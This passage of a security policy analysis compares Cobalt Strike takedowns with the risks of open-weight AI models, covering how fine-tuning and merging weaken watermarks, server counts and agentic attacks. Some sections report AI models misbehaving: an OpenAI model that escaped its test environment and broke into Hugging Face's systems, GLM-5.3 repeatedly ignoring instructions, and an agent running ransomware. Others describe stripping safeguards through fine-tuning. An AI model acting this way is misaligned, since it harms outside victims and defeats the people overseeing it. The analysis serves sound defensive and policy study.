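| Change to the model | Passages recognised, distilled watermark | Passages recognised, GaussMark |
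|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Longest full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| Longest full fine-tuning on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Compression tends to preserve the watermark because it is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Fine-tuning changes that behaviour, so it can change the watermark as well. At a detection rate of 22%, investigators would miss most marked emails, and the 5% false-alarm rate would make a single match weak evidence.

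How much fine-tuning weakens a watermark also depends on what the model writes afterwards. Scharff and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Fine-tuning cut detection from about 98% to about 15–25% for text on the subject of the new training and 28–40% for other text. *OpenStamp* (2026) similarly warns that a watermark can stay strong in general text while weakening in a model's answers to instructions. A gang that fine-tuned a model to write phishing emails would probably weaken the watermark most in those emails, even if it didn't know the watermark was there.

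Better training helps watermarks survive fine-tuning somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the watermark into GPT-2, a small and much older model, using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million or so. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate after fine-tuning on mathematics rose from 48% to between 81% and 91%, depending on the training method. After fine-tuning on web text, it rose only from 47% to about 60%.

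Merging has proved easier to prepare for. Scharff and colleagues simulated merges while training the watermark into the model. This raised detection by 25 percentage points on average, and by 51 at most, with one common merging method. Detection of GaussMark, which had no such preparation, fell from about 89% to 34% after an even merge. The *OpenStamp* watermark survived further training on web text better than its rivals, but all the watermarks tested grew weaker.

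Results for planted fingerprints vary more. In tests for *KinGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning completely erased an earlier fingerprint, Chain&Hash. The new fingerprint remained detectable close to 100% of the time after every merge tested. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived compression and that most models kept them after fine-tuning. *CTCC* (2025) found that ProFlingo, an earlier method, held up fairly well under merging and fine-tuning but poorly when weights were removed. In these studies, designers mostly compare their own method with older ones. The fine-tuning in *KinGuard* also used only two passes through at most 52,000 examples, and a determined user could train for much longer.

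Derivation tests look the most durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) introduces a test whose similarity score stayed close to 1, the value for a perfect match, for every fine-tuned model it examined. The score remained stable when the researchers removed parts of the model. Some older tests that compare the weights directly gave clearly lower scores for some fine-tuned models. A reliable derivation test can show that a company is selling a disguised copy of someone else's model, but not which of the people who downloaded the original made the copy.

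### One public file or a separate copy for each partner

If 100,000 people download a published model, they all receive the same weights and so the same watermark. A developer who detects it in a phishing email learns that the sender probably used this model or one derived from it, but still has 100,000 possible suspects, plus anyone they passed the model to. The watermark also barely helps to link attacks to one another, since two gangs can easily choose the same popular model. A popular cracked copy of Cobalt Strike has the same limitation, because all its users have the same watermark number.

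Suppose the developer gives the weights to 20 vetted partners and plants a different fingerprint in each copy. If a copy appears on a criminal forum, the developer can download it, ask all 20 secret questions and see which one gets the prearranged answer. Cobalt Strike's customer ID could likewise trace a copy to a customer, as long as the program remained unaltered. Fingerprinting works for this purpose only if partners receive the weights themselves. When they use the model through the developer's service, the developer can rely on account records instead.

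A weakened output watermark is also more useful when the developer has the leaked model, provided each copy has its own key. A detector that recognises 22% of marked passages provides little evidence about a single email, but the developer can have the leaked model write 1,000 passages. The right key should flag about 220 of them and a wrong key about 50, a difference far too large to be chance.

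The developer would still need to guard against accusing the wrong partner. If each of the 20 checks had an independent 1% chance of a false match, a copy that came from none of the partners would match at least one of them about 18% of the time. Repeating the tests can make that risk very small. A correct match would show whose copy got out, but not whether the partner leaked it, a dishonest employee did or an intruder stole it.

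## Did takedowns reduce abuse, or move it to other tools?

Abuse of Cobalt Strike has fallen a long way since 2021, and takedowns probably caused some of the decline. They can't have caused all of it, because Beacon was already appearing in fewer serious break-ins before the first court case. Some attackers moved to Sliver and newer frameworks, but the available server counts suggest that these tools made up for only part of the decline. Other attackers seem to have moved to methods that need no framework.

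### Google's detection rules

In November 2022, Google released 165 rules for detecting Cobalt Strike, in the first large effort against cracked copies of the tool. The rules were written in YARA, a language for describing patterns that a scanner should look for in files, and they did not remove any copies from the internet. VirusTotal, a website Google owns, announced them to the researchers who use it in *Stopping Cobalt Strike with YARA* (2022).

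Security Affairs reports that Google found 34 cracked versions of Cobalt Strike, containing 275 different program files. Each version had roughly 10 to 100 templates for building implants and other attack files. The templates changed between releases, so Google could write detection rules for specific versions. To avoid disrupting paying customers, it wrote rules for the older versions that criminals usually had, but not for the current one. In Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*, Greg Sinclair, a Google security engineer, says the aim was to return the tool to legitimate red teams and "make it harder for bad guys to abuse".

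This approach works only while criminals are using older versions, and by spring 2023 they were selling more recent ones. It also protects only the organisations that scan for the patterns, so an attacker whose Beacon failed at one company could use the same server against another.

### The 2023 court case

The next campaign targeted servers running cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Its leaders were Microsoft, Fortra (which owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (a non-profit through which health organisations share warnings about attacks). On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed them to disrupt the servers. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries.

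Microsoft had been taking malware operators to court since 2008, usually over malware that had no lawful users. Some Cobalt Strike servers, however, belonged to paying testers, so Microsoft and Fortra needed a legal argument that covered cracked copies but not licensed ones. They used copyright, arguing that criminals had altered and abused Fortra's code and misused Microsoft's code to build and distribute malware.

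A cracked copy infringes copyright even if its user hasn't attacked anyone yet, so in principle the companies could act against a server without first linking it to a victim or identifying its operator. This was useful because Microsoft did not know exactly who the operators were. Copyright can also help where a New York court has no authority over a hosting company, as in Germany, because German law protects American software too.

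For each server, investigators first had to establish that its copy of Cobalt Strike was unauthorised. They did this by combining data from security products with reverse engineering, or working out how a program operates from its finished code. They then notified the company hosting the server, or a national computer emergency team, and asked for help taking it offline. The court order also let them seize domain names, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike*. They could then direct a seized domain's traffic to a computer they controlled, a technique called sinkholing. Infected machines would keep contacting the old address, but the attackers would no longer receive the messages.

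Fortra has since automated parts of this work. It sends repeated notices until a copy disappears, then watches the sites that complied in case the copy returns. It also asks file-sharing and social media sites to remove cracked copies, and changes the product to block the methods people used to crack earlier versions.

### Operation Morpheus

Police joined in on a larger scale in the last week of June 2024. The National Crime Agency, which led Operation Morpheus, says it and its partners targeted 690 internet addresses running cracked copies, at 129 hosting providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline.

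The preparation took more than two and a half years. Security companies and police shared over 730 pieces of intelligence through a platform, with almost 1.2 million technical traces that could help identify attackers' activity. Police took down some servers themselves. They and the companies sent "abuse notifications", which told providers that they might be hosting malware.

Removing 86% of the addresses in a week shows how much notices can achieve when providers are willing to act. But Morpheus covered only some of the servers. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), by a British security company, counts more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike servers over all of 2024, about ten times as many as Morpheus removed. That count includes licensed servers and some that weren't online in June, so Morpheus probably removed more than a tenth of the criminal servers running that week.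 The National Crime Agency announced no arrests with the operation, and anyone who lost a server could rent another and install the same cracked copy.

### Fortra's 80% figure

In March 2025, Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. The campaign had seized more than 200 domains. The average time between detecting a server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

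Fortra, which sells the product and helps run the campaign, produced the 80% figure itself. It gave no starting number and did not say how it searched or whether a "copy" meant a server or a file. The Record added supportive comments from Fortra and Microsoft but no independent measurement.

The figure could be accurate even if no attacker gave up Cobalt Strike. The number of servers online at any moment depends on how often attackers start new ones and how long each one lasts. Suppose attackers start 100 servers a week and each survives for five weeks. About 500 will be online at once. If takedowns cut survival to one week, the number online will fall by 80%, to about 100, even though attackers are still starting 100 a week.

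Shorter server lifetimes would still help some victims. The attackers who hit Ireland's health service took eight weeks to go from first infection to ransomware. If they had lost a server every week, they would have needed backups to keep control of their implants. The attackers who apparently followed Conti's manual finished in five days, so a takedown after a week would have come too late.

Fortra's worldwide average of less than two weeks is also doubtful. Bridewell found that Cobalt Strike servers in China typically lasted up to a year, and that China hosted nearly 45% of the servers it tracked, excluding machines that only relayed traffic. Even if only 5% of all servers lasted a year and the rest disappeared instantly, the average would be about 2.6 weeks. Fortra's average therefore probably covers only servers that were taken down.

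### What other companies counted

Three other companies have published yearly figures. They measure different things, and none separates licensed copies from cracked ones.

| Year | Mandiant: investigations that found Beacon | Bridewell: Cobalt Strike servers | Recorded Future: Cobalt Strike's share of offensive-tool servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | – | – |
| 2021 | 28% | – | – |
| 2022 | 15% | – | – |
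| 2023 | 10% | about 8,000 | largest, no share given |
| 2024 | 5% | more than 6,000 | about two-thirds |
| 2025 | 2% | 3,944 | just over half |

The first data series, from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), is the most favorable to Fortra. The share of Mandiant's investigations that involved Beacon fell by two-thirds between 2022, the last full year before the court case, and 2024. Beacon had been the malware Mandiant saw most often for five years, but it lost that position in 2025.

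But the largest drop, from 28% to 15% in 2022, came before the court case, and Google released its rules only about six weeks before the end of that year. If Beacon's share had kept falling by almost half each year, it would have reached about 4% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, close to the 5% and 2% that Mandiant recorded. This series therefore shows no sign that the campaign sped up the decline. One year's fall is a weak basis for a projection, however, and the decline might have slowed without the takedowns.

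Several other changes could have started the decline, including better detection of Beacon and the 2022 break-up of Conti, one of Beacon's heaviest users. If antivirus software stopped more Beacons early, fewer would appear in Mandiant's cases even if attackers kept trying to use them.

Bridewell's count fell much less than Fortra's, from about 8,000 servers in 2023 to more than 6,000 in 2024, a drop of at most 25%. If 80% of the unauthorised servers disappeared and all the licensed ones stayed, unauthorised servers could have made up no more than about 31% of the total in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked copies.

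The two counts may differ mainly because they use different methods. Bridewell counts the distinct addresses it sees in a year, so an attacker who has to replace a server five times adds five more to the total. Fast takedowns can therefore raise the yearly count while reducing the number of servers online at once.

Reports from the campaign's first year conflict for a similar reason. Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* says the number of infected addresses "plummeted" after April 2023. Intelligent CISO, using Bridewell's data, reports that use of Cobalt Strike rose by 27% from January to December 2023. Recorded Future's *2023 Adversary Infrastructure Report* (2024) questioned whether the campaign had worked, since Cobalt Strike was still the most common offensive tool Recorded Future detected. Apparently, Microsoft was counting infected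 machines and the other two were counting attackers' servers. Both results could be right, because seizing one domain can cut off many infected machines.

Recorded Future tracked more tools in 2025 and saw only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections themselves. The most recent data show that attackers still use the product. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) lists Cobalt Strike among the ten malware families that users most often submitted for analysis in the first half of 2026, and Beacon among the tools most often linked to what attackers did after exploiting a flaw. Beacon's place on that list is due in large part to a single campaign, StrikeShark, whose operators used the same set of tools with 13 flaws.

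### How much of the fall did other frameworks replace?

Bridewell's reports for 2024 and 2025 allow a comparison of Cobalt Strike's losses with other frameworks' gains. Sliver's share of offensive-tool servers rose from about 15% to 23%, mainly because there were fewer servers running other tools. The total fell by about a third, from more than 15,000 servers to the 10,272 in Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), so Sliver's larger share does not show that attackers switched in large numbers.

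The 2024 numbers below come from applying Bridewell's percentages to a total of 15,000, so they are approximate.

| Framework | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 6,300 | 3,944 | −2,360 |
| Sliver | 2,250 | 2,381 | +130 |
| Brute Ratel | 600 | 315 | −285 |
| AdaptixC2 | not tracked | 153 | +153 at most |
| All others | 5,850 | 3,479 | −2,370 |
| Total | 15,000 | 10,272 | −4,730 |

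Sliver and AdaptixC2 together gained about 280 servers, or 12% of what Cobalt Strike lost. Brute Ratel lost about as many as those two gained. The row for other tools includes Mythic, with about 510 servers in 2025, and Havoc, with about 480. Even if Mythic and Havoc had had no servers in 2024, the four tools' combined gains would have replaced only a little over half of Cobalt Strike's loss. Both were already in use, so the actual share is lower.

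The table also gives a reason to doubt that takedowns caused most of Cobalt Strike's loss that year. The number of servers for all the other tools combined fell by about 27%, although the campaign did not target them. The same percentage fall would have removed about 1,720 Cobalt Strike servers, leaving roughly 640 of the lost servers to be explained by causes specific to Cobalt Strike, including takedowns. Attackers may have relied less on frameworks in general, or Bridewell may have been able to see fewer of their servers. Bridewell warns that attackers are getting better at hiding them.

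The location of the servers suggests the same thing. Takedown notices should have the most effect where hosting companies cooperate, yet by Bridewell's percentages, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell less in the United States (about 30%) than in China (about 40%). Replacement servers may have inflated the American count. Bridewell had also expected attackers' move away from Cobalt Strike in 2024 to be clearest in countries such as the United States. But most of the new Brute Ratel servers were in China, where a Cobalt Strike server could stay online for a year.

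All of this depends on Bridewell's count of Cobalt Strike servers for 2025, which is uncertain. The report uses 3,944 servers in its comparison with 2024, but elsewhere it gives more than 6,000 addresses for 2025. If the higher figure is the comparable one, there was no clear drop in Cobalt Strike servers for other frameworks to make up.

Mandiant's investigations provide a separate check. In 2025, the eighth most common malware family appeared in 1.2% of them, and Mandiant doesn't name any of the newer frameworks among the top eight. Sliver, Brute Ratel, Havoc, Mythic and AdaptixC2 therefore each appeared in at most about 1.2% of investigations, or 6% in total. Beacon's share had fallen by 26 percentage points since 2021, so these five replaced less than a quarter of what it lost, even if nobody used them in 2021.

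Attackers may not have directly replaced many of the missing Beacons. Mandiant describes some attackers using programs already on the victim's network, and others phoning employees to trick them into giving access to online services. An attacker who can copy customer records from an online service doesn't need an implant. These changes are also a form of displacement, but attackers had several reasons for them besides takedowns, including better detection of malware on company computers.

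Server counts also differ on which frameworks are growing. Sliver is the clear second in Bridewell's data, but Recorded Future saw it lose fifth place to RedGuard, whose share rose from about 2% to 5%. RedGuard sits in front of a command-and-control server and blocks unwanted traffic, such as researchers' scans, so some of its growth could come from operators hiding Cobalt Strike servers.

AdaptixC2 is still small but has grown quickly. In December 2025 Bridewell tracked 93 of its servers, compared with 65 for Havoc and 63 for Brute Ratel. AdaptixC2's known users include the ransomware gang Black Basta, which also used Brute Ratel that year. Gangs like this can keep several frameworks available, so they still have a tool if they lose one.

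### How quickly malware services came back

Operation Endgame, a series of international police actions that began in May 2024, had a different target, mostly services that get malware onto victims' machines for other criminals. A single group usually develops the malware, runs the main servers and rents out access, so police can target that group and its servers. According to Bridewell, the May 2025 phase took down more than 300 servers and 650 domains, and the November phase took down 1,025 servers.

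Even so, several services returned within months. The table includes two actions from before Endgame and a separate one by Microsoft and police in several countries against LummaC2, a password-stealing service.

| Service | Takedown | First return | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 | Irregular activity, apparently over by mid-2023 |
| QakBot | August 2023 | November 2023 | Almost 40 new servers and one small campaign |
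| DanaBot | May 2025 (Endgame) | Second half of 2025 | 10 to 30 servers at a time |
| LummaC2 | May 2025 | Never fully stopped | Most common infostealer of 2025 in Recorded Future's data |
| Rhadamanthys | November 2025 (Endgame) | None reported in 2025 | Sharp fall by the end of the year |

Most of the services that returned were smaller than before, so the takedowns did some lasting damage. The criminals who depended on them often recovered faster than the services did. The group behind QakBot still had its system for sending malicious email, and Recorded Future reports that the group used it to send two other programs, Pikabot and DarkGate. After the first phase of Endgame, newer services such as Latrodectus and CastleLoader grew. Police targeted Bumblebee and TrickBot in 2024 and had to target them again in 2025. Bridewell describes the result among infostealers as "rotation rather than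 eradication", and Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) says police action often had only a temporary effect.

These figures also depend heavily on what each company can detect. LummaC2 accounted for more than 35% of the infostealer servers that Recorded Future found in 2025, but only 0.6% of those Bridewell tracked. The displacement figures come from the same kind of data, so a gap this large is a reason to be cautious about them too.

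Recorded Future lists several factors that affect whether a takedown lasts, including whether the operators are in custody, whether police seized all their servers and whether they had a backup plan. By those standards, the Cobalt Strike campaign had poor prospects. Its targets were mostly unidentified, and each had a working copy of the program that didn't depend on anyone else's server, so no arrest could have shut down all the cracked copies. Fortra and its partners could only keep removing servers, which may be why the data show a gradual decline instead of a collapse and a comeback.

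### Why the same campaign would be harder against Sliver

Fortra could go to court because it owned the software and could show that a copy was unauthorised. Sliver and Havoc are open source, so a criminal's copy does not usually infringe copyright. Police can still seize a Sliver server, and a hosting company can close the account for breaking its rules, but somebody first has to show that the server is involved in a crime, which takes more work per server. Microsoft might be able to object if it found its own code in other tools.

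Investigators also have to find the servers. Cobalt Strike servers were fairly easy to find because many operators kept the tool's recognisable settings and exposed the servers directly to the internet. Programs such as RedGuard make scanning less reliable, and the operators who use them are probably among the more capable.

A takedown notice works only if the hosting company acts on it. Hosting companies could also curb abuse of AI models on rented computers, but attackers can choose companies that ignore complaints. LummaC2's operators used to hide their servers behind Cloudflare, a large American company that relays traffic for websites. After the May 2025 takedown, they moved mostly to hosts that tolerate crime, and by late 2025 Recorded Future saw periods when they seemed to use only such hosts.

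## Where does the comparison between frameworks and open-weight models hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for control after release, because nobody can recall a published framework or model, and users can modify both. It is weakest on the skill an attacker needs. The operator of a framework has to make the decisions, while an AI agent (a model connected to tools, which it uses repeatedly to pursue a goal) makes many of them itself. Frameworks probably gave novices little help with serious attacks, but the same may not be true of agents.

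### Eight features compared

The last column shows whether each difference makes abuse of open-weight models more or less likely than abuse of frameworks.

| Feature | Frameworks | Open-weight models | Effect on abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed | The operator chooses each step | An agent can choose many steps | More likely |
| Cost to run | An ordinary computer is enough | The strongest models need data-centre chips | Less likely, while those chips stay expensive |
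| Visible servers | Victims' machines must be able to reach the server | The model needs no outside connections | More likely |
| Recognisable traces | Many victims get the same implant | A model can write new code for each victim | More likely |
| Updates | Cracked copies fall behind; free tools don't | Anyone can download the next model | More likely than with Cobalt Strike |
| Legal owner | Fortra can act against cracked copies, but copies of Sliver are lawful | Downloaded copies are usually lawful | More likely than with Cobalt Strike, about the same as with Sliver |
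| Recall after release | Sellers can revoke some licences; nobody can recall free tools | Nobody can recall the weights | About the same as with free tools |
| Usefulness to defenders | Rehearsing attacks, writing detection rules | Finding and fixing flaws, analysing attacks | Less likely, if defenders use them |

Cost is the clearest difference in defenders' favour. The security researcher Joshua Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), runs on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips (Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*). At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that comes to about $17,000 a month. The $60,000 that Conti spent to get Cobalt Strike would cover about three and a half months. A novice could rent the same machine for a day for less than $600, so the price limits long campaigns more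 than experiments. Saxe also expects compressed versions to need less hardware.

Investigators found many Cobalt Strike servers by scanning the internet, but a model can run on a computer that accepts no outside connections. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models. But Ollama accepts only local connections by default, so a scan misses anyone who keeps that setting. An intruder who uses a hidden model usually still needs a server to control the victim's machines, and defenders can look for that server.

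Code written by a model may also be harder to recognise than a standard implant. Watermarks in a model's output rarely solve this, since fine-tuning weakens them. However, an agent that installs Sliver leaves the same traces as a person who installs it.

Updates also work differently. A program that connects a model to hacking tools, often called a harness, can improve without any work from its developer because users can replace its model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that the success rate of one harness, cochise, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared from late 2025. Its examples of those models are closed, but users could switch to each new open-weight model in the same way.

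Attempts to withdraw these tools have gone much as they did with Empire. After ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, disappeared from GitHub, researchers counted 8,427 exposed control consoles, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal (The Hacker News, *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway*, 2026). They counted by internet address, so a console that moved could appear twice, and some users may have been testers. Even so, the removal didn't stop people from installing ARTEX.

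Developers have more control before release. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese company, removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Cobalt Strike's seller did something similar when it removed encryption from the trial edition. But users can train a model further to restore what the developer took out. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) says that selecting training data makes models about ten times more resistant to such changes, but that current techniques withstand a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning at best. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

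Hugging Face's experience shows how useful an open-weight model can be to defenders. In July 2026 the company disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) says the company's analysts first tried to study the attack with leading closed models, which did not work. Happe and colleagues say that Anthropic's Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards. The company then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to contain the attack, according to *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open models, but the problem was real, because an investigator has to give the model large amounts of malicious material and a safeguard may not be able to tell the investigator from an attacker.

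### When the tool makes the decisions

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a lack of skill limited what novices could do with frameworks, and agents may supply that skill. Happe and colleagues argue that older tools had limits on what they could do, how much damage they could cause and who could use them. Metasploit loosened the limit on users, but it still had a fixed collection of exploits and needed an operator to choose the target. Agents loosen all three limits at once, so one limit no longer compensates for the lack of another.

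An attack in late June 2026 gives this objection some support. The security company Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, the company describes an agent that got in through a known software flaw, stole passwords, moved to a database server, encrypted data and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 pieces of code, and when one failed, it diagnosed the error and installed a corrected version in 31 seconds. Michael Clark of Sysdig said the skill needed to run a full ransomware operation had "dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent". Sysdig found evidence of several models, so the case is better evidence about agents in general than about open-weight models.

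The usual reply is that people still have to choose targets, launder money, keep the operation secret and hold on to access. A person chose JadePuffer's victim and set up the servers, so Happe and colleagues go too far in describing it as entirely the work of a model. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that didn't come from the victim's systems, so somebody had probably stolen it earlier.

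The attacker also failed at the business side. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, notes that the operator hadn't made sure the decryption keys were saved and had given no Bitcoin address for payment (Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). This difficulty seems to be common. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), drawing on more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe administration, customer management and turning proceeds into cash as a key barrier to expanding many criminal businesses.

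Attackers who use AI agents also have trouble staying hidden. JadePuffer's agent ran its code in rapid succession and annotated it with plain-language notes about its aims, which left investigators plenty of evidence. An agent that disobeys its operator could make secrecy even harder. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

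The reply is less convincing on persistence and targets. Sysdig includes persistence, the technical work of keeping access, among the steps that JadePuffer's agent handled, but the attack doesn't show whether an agent could stay unnoticed for eight weeks, as the attackers did at Ireland's health service. As for targets, the agent that broke into Hugging Face was an OpenAI model being tested on its hacking ability. According to Happe and colleagues, it escaped its test environment and broke into outside systems to get the solution to the challenge. It chose a victim that nobody had given it, though it wasn't seeking a ransom.

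JadePuffer's operator couldn't have collected a ransom, but the victim still lost data, and paying wouldn't have recovered it without the keys. The reply therefore applies mainly to novices who want money. Someone who wants to cause damage doesn't need to launder anything, and an agent could remove much of the difficulty that a framework left for them.

### Saxe's argument about logging

Saxe's argument is more about secrecy than skill. Attackers could already use closed models by opening fake accounts and disguising their requests, but the provider kept a record. If the provider later discovered the attackers, that record would expose their methods, goals and targets. He compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison where a guard could be watching any inmate at any time. He thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until the release of GLM-5.2, which they can run privately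 and easily retrain to accept any request.

Logging didn't deter everyone. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyses attackers' requests to cloud-based AI, made through programs such as Claude Code and Cursor and recorded in files that Cisco Talos collected from the attackers' own machines. We can't tell from these records how many others logging did deter. They may also overrepresent careless attackers, since Talos was able to obtain their files. Saxe offers no measurement either, so the size of the deterrent effect is unknown.

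Logging never deterred abuse of penetration testing frameworks, because their developers don't see what users do. Open-weight models give attackers the same privacy, so the comparison holds well on this point. We can't tell from the record how much logging would have reduced abuse, because nobody tried it.

Privacy probably most benefits those with the most to hide. A spy agency could lose a whole operation if a provider read its requests, while a novice may not know that the provider keeps records. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe discusses how states will train open-weight models into cyber weapons, which is expert uplift in the terms used for frameworks.

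### Hardware and hosting companies

Once the weights are public, the people who supply computing power are the main remaining control point. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish three places where someone can run an open-weight model:

- **A specialised hosting service** knows which model each customer is using, and could check requests or close accounts.
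- **A general cloud company** rents out the computer and can shut it down, but it may not know what the customer is running.
- **The user's own hardware** leaves nobody in a position to watch. A chip seller could check buyers, but it would have no control after the sale.

The exposed Ollama machines give a rough idea of what share of the machines running open-weight models cloud companies could shut down. SentinelLABS found 32% of them at the largest cloud companies, which can disable a machine or cut it off. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, and nobody has an equivalent power over a computer in someone's home. A further 16% had no clear classification.

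Those percentages probably understate the hosts' power over the strongest models. The most common models on the exposed machines had 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for ordinary hardware. GLM-5.2 needs eight data-centre chips, which few people have at home, so someone who wants to run it will more often have to rent them. The hosts' power will shrink as compression improves.

Hosts would still find models harder to police than cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, because a copy of a model, like a copy of Sliver, is usually lawful. A host therefore has to look at what the customer is doing with it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching software for flaws isn't necessarily misuse, which makes it hard to tell attackers from testers even when someone can see the requests. Customers with confidential data may also refuse to let a host read them.

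Attackers can avoid cooperative hosts. Saxe expects a black market in access to privately run models, much like the markets for malware and stolen passwords. Attackers can also use other people's exposed machines without paying, although most of the models on them are weak.

Sites that distribute models can remove harmful copies but don't always do so quickly. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five "uncensored" models rigged to infect their users' computers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, and all five were still online on 27 November 2026. Ready-made copies like these mostly endanger people who can't remove a model's safeguards themselves.

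### When does publication help defenders more?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a general way to answer this question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps most in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", where attackers are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. If the published material is very easy to use, the zone extends to novices.

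To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether it tells defenders anything new, how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists and how easily it can spread. Publishing ordinary software flaws helps defenders because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can be installed automatically. Many AI misuses are harder to fix. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting familiar voices. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases.

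Metasploit fits that account of software flaws fairly well. Experts gained little because they could write their own exploits, while less skilled people gained a working collection. Each exploit also gave defenders a particular flaw to fix. Publishing an exploit favoured defenders when a patch existed and organisations installed it, and attackers when the exploit came before the patch.

Publishing GLM-5.3's weights is riskier than publishing a framework. Few attackers could pay to train such a model, and Shevlane and Dafoe expected published weights to be especially useful to people without that money. An agent also reduces the skill needed to apply the knowledge, which widens the Goldilocks zone. Defenders can use the model to find flaws in their own software, but no single patch removes its general ability to attack. A patch still stops the model from exploiting an old flaw, but the defence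 against a convincing email to an employee is much less certain.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues ask the narrower question of how much risk an open model adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. The table shows their six-step test applied to the same two releases.

| Step | Metasploit, 2003 | GLM-5.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Less skilled people run exploits for known flaws | Small groups or novices use an agent to break into networks |
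| Existing risk | Attackers already share exploits, many of them unreliable | Attackers have frameworks, older open models and fake accounts with closed ones |
| Existing defences | Patches, often installed late | Patches, monitoring and several layers of protection |
| Evidence of added risk | Attacks often start earlier when exploits are public; few documented novice successes | Completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once |
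| Ease of new defences | Fairly high, since each exploit targets a particular flaw | Mixed: defenders can use the model too, but can't remove its abilities |
| Main uncertainty | What its users would have done without it | Whether it succeeds reliably against defended networks |

By this test, Metasploit added a modest risk that patches could reduce. GLM-5.3 probably adds some risk, because it completed three scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model. But it trailed the leading models, and completing a scenario "at least once" is weak evidence of reliability.

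How much GLM-5.3 adds also depends on what older models can do. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with a good harness could break into most networks. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but if he is right, GLM-5.3 adds less than its test result suggests, because the older models were already public.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to automated searches for software flaws in February 2024, they found a low marginal risk. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the finding is out of date, but the test's steps are still useful.

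The two methods can disagree about the same release. A marginal-risk test against today's technology counts other published models as part of the existing risk, so each new model may seem to add little even if a series of them adds a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The release of AdaptixC2 raised the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, so their test could also compare a release with a world where every developer held back. They warn that the test doesn't weigh risks against benefits and so can't settle a release decision alone.

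### Which parts of the record carry over?

The evidence on recall applies strongly to open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw published weights any more than they could withdraw Empire. Risky Business, a security news outlet, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The framework record supports that view for models already published, but much less for models that are still private. Organised groups should also keep their advantage, since they already have targets and ways to collect money. Watching for what intruders do inside a network should remain useful too, because an AI agent still has to get passwords and move between machines.

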